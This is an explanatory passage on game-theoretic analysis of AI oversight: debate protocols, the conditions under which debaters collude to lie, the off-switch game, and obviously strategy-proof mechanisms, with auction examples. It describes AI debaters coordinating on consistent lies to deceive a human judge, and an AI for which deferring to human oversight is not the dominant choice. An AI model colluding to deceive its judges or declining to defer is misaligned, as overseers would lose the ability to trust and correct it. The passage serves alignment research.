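*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are two-player zero-sum games. Debate makes the players opponents by rewarding one at the other's expense, but this works only if they care about winning. Two systems that would both rather deceive the judge than win have no reason to expose each other. Rewarding both for honesty doesn't solve the problem, because the judge can't recognise honesty directly. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

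Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, shows what can happen when debaters share rewards. The debaters choose in turn between a true and a false answer, and each sees the earlier choices. The answer with more supporters wins. A tie goes to the true answer because it is slightly easier to support. A randomly chosen supporter of the winning answer gets the reward. Each debater also very slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

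If all the debaters reason by backward induction, they all tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd. With two debaters, a lone liar would lose the tie, so both are honest. With three, suppose the first tells the truth and the second lies. The third has a 50% chance of the reward whichever side it joins, so it lies, because it slightly prefers lying. The second debater foresees this and lies, because a 50% chance is better than the one-in-three chance it would get if all three were honest. The first foresees that and lies, and the others join it.

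This result depends on what the debaters believe about later movers. If the first two thought the third was more than two thirds likely to break a tie in favour of the truth, all three would be honest. The pattern also reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right. Sornwanee has to assume subgame-perfect play, and one debater playing well does not guarantee that the truth will win.

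### Choices that are obviously best

A designer who can choose the rules may be able to give players something better than a guaranteed minimum payoff. A rule is strategy-proof if every player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Shengwu Li introduced a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, which requires every player to have an obviously dominant strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever a player might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing.

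Suppose a painting is worth 50 to a bidder in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. The bidder should stay in until the price reaches 50 and then leave, and doesn't need to predict what the others will do later to see this. Leaving at 30 gives a payoff of 0, while staying in until 50 gives at least 0. Staying in past 50 can't gain anything.

In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding 50 is also dominant, but not obviously so. A bid of 50 might lose and earn nothing, whereas a bid of 40 might win at a price close to 0. To see that 50 is better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. Li shows that a player with limited reasoning ability can recognise a strategy as dominant exactly when it is obviously dominant.

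Most choices in the earlier models fail this test. At move 3 of the delegation game, stopping gives the developer 3, but going on might give it 5. In the off-switch game, deferring isn't obviously dominant for the AI system, because the human could mistakenly approve a harmful action, while acting without asking might turn out well.

Nobody appears to have shown that any rule for overseeing AI systems is obviously strategy-proof. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) develops a general theory of designing rules for AI agents, with scalable oversight as one example. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) finds penalties that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but only if every profitable lie has some chance of being detected. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategy-proof rules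 for people reporting their preferences, a different problem from supervising an AI system.

Under the debate rules that make Bob pick claims at random, Alice is certain to win by being honest if she can answer every smaller claim and has a suitable argument. No other strategy can do better, so honesty is obviously dominant for her by Li's definition if she wants to win. Bob has no obviously dominant strategy, because picking at random usually fails to catch a lie in a single debate, and another choice might have caught it.

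Players also have to trust whoever runs the game. In the sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer could invent a bid just below the highest one to raise the price. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2017) assume that an auctioneer will break the rules whenever doing so is profitable and no single bidder would notice. In their setting, the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one that gives the auctioneer no reason to cheat. An AI system might likewise recognise its best choice under the announced rules but doubt that its developer is following them.
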